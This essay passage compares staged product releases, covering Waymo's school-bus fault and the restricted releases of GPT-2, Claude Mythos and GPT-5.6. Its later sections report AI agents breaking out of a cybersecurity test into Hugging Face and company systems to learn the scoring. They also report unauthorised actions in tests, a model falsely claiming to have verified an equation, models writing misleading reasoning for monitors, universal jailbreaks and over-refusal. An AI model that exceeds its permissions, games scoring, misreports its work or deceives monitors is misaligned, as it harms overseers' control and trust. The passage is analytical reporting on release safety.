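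Waymo says it has significantly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. If that is right, a later repair may have worked. There were about 20 school weeks between late March and early November, so even one citation every two weeks would have meant about ten in total. But the claim comes from Waymo, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

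Austin was unusually good at recording these incidents because all 519 of its school buses have cameras. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, since many other places don't have them. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, but this is reassuring only if its buses were equipped to record them.

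### Whether Waymo should have stopped at school hours

The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district argued that Waymo shouldn't endanger students while it worked on a repair. In one recording, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of 22 recordings.

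Waymo refused. It believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also pointed to the lack of collisions, and told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it wanted its cars to do better than human drivers around school buses.

Human drivers often break this law too, and Austin records a little over 7,000 violations a year. Waymo's 24 in about half a school year are roughly 0.7% of the total for that period, so its violation rate would be lower than that of human drivers only if its cars made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met the buses. The comparison matters less here than for crashes, because one software fault can affect every car in the fleet and the company can remove that risk for part of the day by changing its schedule.

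Waymo restricted freeway driving while it repaired another fault, which could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's record of the 2026 recall. For the school bus fault, it left the cars in service and relied on the patch. A pause during school hours would have removed about eight hours of service a day, but it would have protected students from both the original fault and the remote worker's mistake.

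### Measurement, detection and repair

The three cases call for different remedies, and a longer trial with few users would have helped in only some of them.

| | GPT-4o | Claude routing fault | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main failure | Measurement | Detection | Repair |
| Time until the first full repair | About 5 days | 30 days | About 9 weeks after wide release |
| Would a longer small trial have helped? | Only with a different measure | Only with a much more sensitive test | Probably for the software fault, but less so for the remote worker's mistake |

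OpenAI could repair its fault fastest because the previous version was ready to use. Waymo attributes its software fault to the August release, so going back to the earlier version should also have worked. Waymo wrote a patch instead, perhaps because the older version lacked other improvements, and finished installing it in mid-November. A rollback is usually a safer first response to a regression than a new patch, since engineers already know how the old version behaves.

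In each case, parts that seemed harmless on their own caused a failure together. OpenAI combined several promising changes, Anthropic removed a workaround that was hiding another fault, and Waymo's new predictions triggered an old feature. Tests of individual changes are therefore poor evidence of how the finished product will behave.

People outside the companies also helped find the faults. Anthropic thanked users who had submitted specific examples, and Austin's cameras provided a count that Waymo didn't control. An airline could get similar help by giving customers an easy way to dispute a refund decision and having someone other than the supplier count the disputes.

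### Incidents that companies never publish

Incident reports are good evidence of how a release process can fail, but they don't show how often it fails. Suppose one developer makes 100 faulty updates and catches 95 before release, while another makes five and catches none. Each would publish five incident reports. A reader who saw only the reports couldn't tell that the first developer has a much better testing process.

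Companies have little reason to write about a fault that a canary release caught in an hour. Azure's Gandalf team did publish a count of the failures it caught, but OpenAI and Anthropic give no comparable figure in their accounts. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but doesn't say how many versions it rejected.

The reports are also biased towards faults that people can see. Users noticed flattery and Thai characters, and cameras recorded cars passing buses. A refund assistant's mistakes often go unnoticed, so nobody reports them.

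Companies also decide what to include in a report, even when the law requires one. Waymo counted 12 citations for the fault it described, while the school district counted 19 violations in Austin alone. The figures cover slightly different periods and kinds of event, so both could be correct.

An airline choosing a supplier should therefore ask for more than incident reports. It could ask how many updates the supplier stopped at each stage over the past year, what was wrong with them, and how many faults customers found first.

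## Restricted release of the most capable models

Most staged rollouts protect users from a system's mistakes. AI companies also restrict very capable models to keep them away from people who might misuse them and to give others time to prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted models in 2026. Outsiders have learned much less about ordinary reliability from these releases than they would from a typical pilot.

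### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company therefore released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and how credible people found its writing in a Cornell University survey.

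| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In an ordinary rollout, the system stays much the same while the number of users grows. With GPT-2, anyone could download each version once it was released, but each version was larger than the one before. OpenAI therefore had to judge how far the lessons from one version applied to the next. One reason it gave for releasing the largest version was that the text it produced was only slightly more credible than the second-largest version's.

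In August, OpenAI planned to finish the staged release by putting out the largest model within a few months, unless it changed its mind because of misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or findings from its research partners. It didn't set a fixed test for that decision.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. On the public forums it monitored, people discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little skill. It acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals were harder to observe. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but if GPT-2 wrote 1% of articles and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, only about one in six flagged articles would be GPT-2's.

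Withholding GPT-2 probably gained only a few months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large.

GPT-2's unreliability also gave some protection against misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from the model without a person checking them, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output became more reliable. Improving a model's reliability can therefore help spammers as well as legitimate users such as airlines.

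### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Fortune (2026) reported that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave access to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's programme page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, describes this as a "head start" for defenders.

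On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These conditions concern who needs protection and who can keep the model secure, and did not depend on how often Mythos Preview makes mistakes.

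By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is strong evidence of capability, but measuring reliability would also require counting false reports and missed flaws. Anthropic reported that the model could now find flaws faster than people could verify and repair them.

General release depended on safeguards against misuse. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. By mid-June, it had nevertheless released Fable 5, which has similar abilities but blocks or limits work in risky areas. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was available only to selected partners.

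The US Commerce Department then banned foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic suspended both for all customers. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to about 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a retrained filter. Techopedia reports that, in a government test, the filter blocked more than 99% of attempts to use a technique that had bypassed the old safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, because researchers could get the same behaviour from older and rival models.

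The test is good evidence that the repair worked against one known technique, although even a 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

The restrictions on Mythos may be permanent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Fable's safeguards reduced its performance only slightly on one scientific benchmark, where it scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%.

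*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, compares the release with GPT-2's and criticises Anthropic for promoting its safety worries while withholding the model. Ten thousand serious flaws are much stronger evidence of danger than anything OpenAI had found about GPT-2, although such warnings can also be good publicity.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science offices and was the first such request before a model's release. On June 26, OpenAI gave access to about 20 organisations. The government had approved each one individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

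In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks. The announcement didn't give a test score or failure rate that the model had to meet before wider release. OpenAI planned to release the model widely "in the coming weeks" and did so 13 days later, on July 9.

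The government's role in that decision is unclear. The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department had signed off on the release after weeks of testing. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official objecting that OpenAI didn't need permission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials.

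The best evidence of specific repairs comes from outside testers. Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on June 3, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before general release. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, in every round of its testing. It often needed only hours to develop them. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

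These testers had special access and could see more of how the safeguards worked than any customer could. The private organisations had also started testing more than three weeks before the preview. The preview gave OpenAI more time to act on the testers' findings, but OpenAI could have got the same findings without the 20 customers.

### What changed between the two stages

OpenAI published a safety report, or system card, at each stage of GPT-5.6's release. The table compares results from the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with those published at general release. All the results are for Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, except the two monitor results, which cover the safeguards for the whole family.

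| Measure | June 26 | July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cybersecurity cases caught by the monitor | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Dangerous biology cases caught by the monitor | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Harmless biology requests the model didn't refuse | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Score for resisting hidden instructions in search results and tools | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Score on medical questions from professionals | 60.5 | 60.5 |
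| Forecast harassment per 100,000 turns | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Only the cybersecurity monitor's results changed. The monitor missed fewer dangerous requests (25.1%, down from 28.4%) but more dangerous answers (20.2%, up from 19.0%). The medical results are identical down to the average length of the answers, so OpenAI probably reprinted the June figures instead of repeating the test. Both cards also include a larger improvement. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 10% to 0% after repairs, so OpenAI must have made those repairs before the preview began.

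The July card adds to its main findings that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They can also block harmless work, so users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. For the user, an unnecessary block is an ordinary reliability failure. If the old safeguards blocked one legitimate request in 10,000 and false alarms grew in proportion, the new ones would block one in 1,000.

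OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, and planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks. This was the part of the preview most relevant to reliability. The closest measure in the table is the 98.9% for harmless biology requests, but it covers only refusals by the model, not blocks by the monitor.

Twenty organisations are also a narrow sample, even if they use a model heavily. If each ran 10,000 tasks a day, they would complete 2.6 million in 13 days, enough to reveal a random failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. But a fault that affects one organisation in 100, because of how its systems are set up, would have an 82% chance of affecting none of the 20. With the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, that chance would be 13%. GPT-5.6's preview also left out ChatGPT, so OpenAI couldn't observe ordinary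 users until general release.

Some problems emerge only after wider use. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September, partly in response to complaints that the model refused too many legitimate requests. By then, the evidence from GPT-5.6's preview was partly out of date because OpenAI had released new versions of two of the three models in August, though the July versions stayed in use in Codex.

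### Internal use

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it heavily, which is itself a form of deployment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used for coding, agentic work and generating data. If 2,000 employees each gave a model 50 tasks a day, a failure that happens once in a million tasks would occur about every ten days. Agents inside an AI company may also have access to its code and research computers, so each failure can do more damage.

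In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently for the most part to learn how the test was scored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems. No customer was using these agents, so limits on customer access couldn't have prevented the incident.

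Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from test environments. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. A company can also stage its internal use of a model, for example by starting with a few agents that can't reach outside systems and adding agents and permissions as it gains evidence that the agents stay within their limits.

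Internal use can reveal ordinary failures too. While OpenAI's staff were using Sol, the company's monitor found that the model had claimed in a research draft to have computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. OpenAI cautions that such results don't directly measure safety for customers, because staff use the model differently.

### Open weights

A developer can switch off or repair a model that runs on its own servers. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights (its learned parameters), because anyone can then keep a copy. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't make people install it or delete the old one. Any test meant to prevent irreversible harm therefore has to come before publication. OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage of GPT-2's release at any time, but it couldn't have withdrawn the versions people had already downloaded.

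A developer can first offer the model on its own servers and publish the weights later. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers should therefore run the most important tests before even a limited release.

A pilot on the developer's servers can also make an open-weight model look safer than it will be after release. Much of GPT-5.6's protection comes from separate software that checks answers as the model writes them and looks for suspicious accounts. Someone running a model on their own computer could leave out such checks. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to know how their models behave without those checks and after someone retrains them, as Middlebury's researchers did with GPT-2.

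Open weights have an advantage for ordinary reliability. An airline that runs its own copy of a model, for example, decides when to update, so a supplier can't unexpectedly replace a version that works. If an update causes a regression, the airline can return to the old version.

### The dispute over unreleased models

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources described the debate and said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

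Part of the concern is that the usual evidence is becoming less trustworthy. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. If so, a pilot might detect few failures because the model behaves well or because the monitor misses more of them. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's replay tests of Astra.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

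Mills relies on anonymous sources and doesn't give failure rates for the models or say what share of employees have these concerns. But the companies don't dispute in their quoted replies that the models are hard to control, and the July incident supports Anthropic's point about internal use. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but doesn't make it fail less often per task. It also means fewer outsiders can find its faults.

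### Requirements before and after release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, GPT-5.6 reached the "High" level of risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not "Critical", the highest level. Before general release, an internal advisory group reviewed the safeguards, and OpenAI decided the safeguards reduced the risk enough. After release, OpenAI continued to test the safeguards with automated attacks, fix reported weaknesses and act against accounts that misused the models.

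In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It later announced a broad release in which only trusted testers would initially get the strongest of these capabilities. The same month, Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

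Fortune (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order directed US federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before broader release. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government could also use binding export controls.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks. They must also protect the models from theft and track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market,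 so its coverage of internal use is less clear.

These requirements mainly address severe harm, and none limits how often a general-purpose model can make ordinary mistakes. An airline whose supplier has met all of them still has to measure how often the model refunds the wrong customer.
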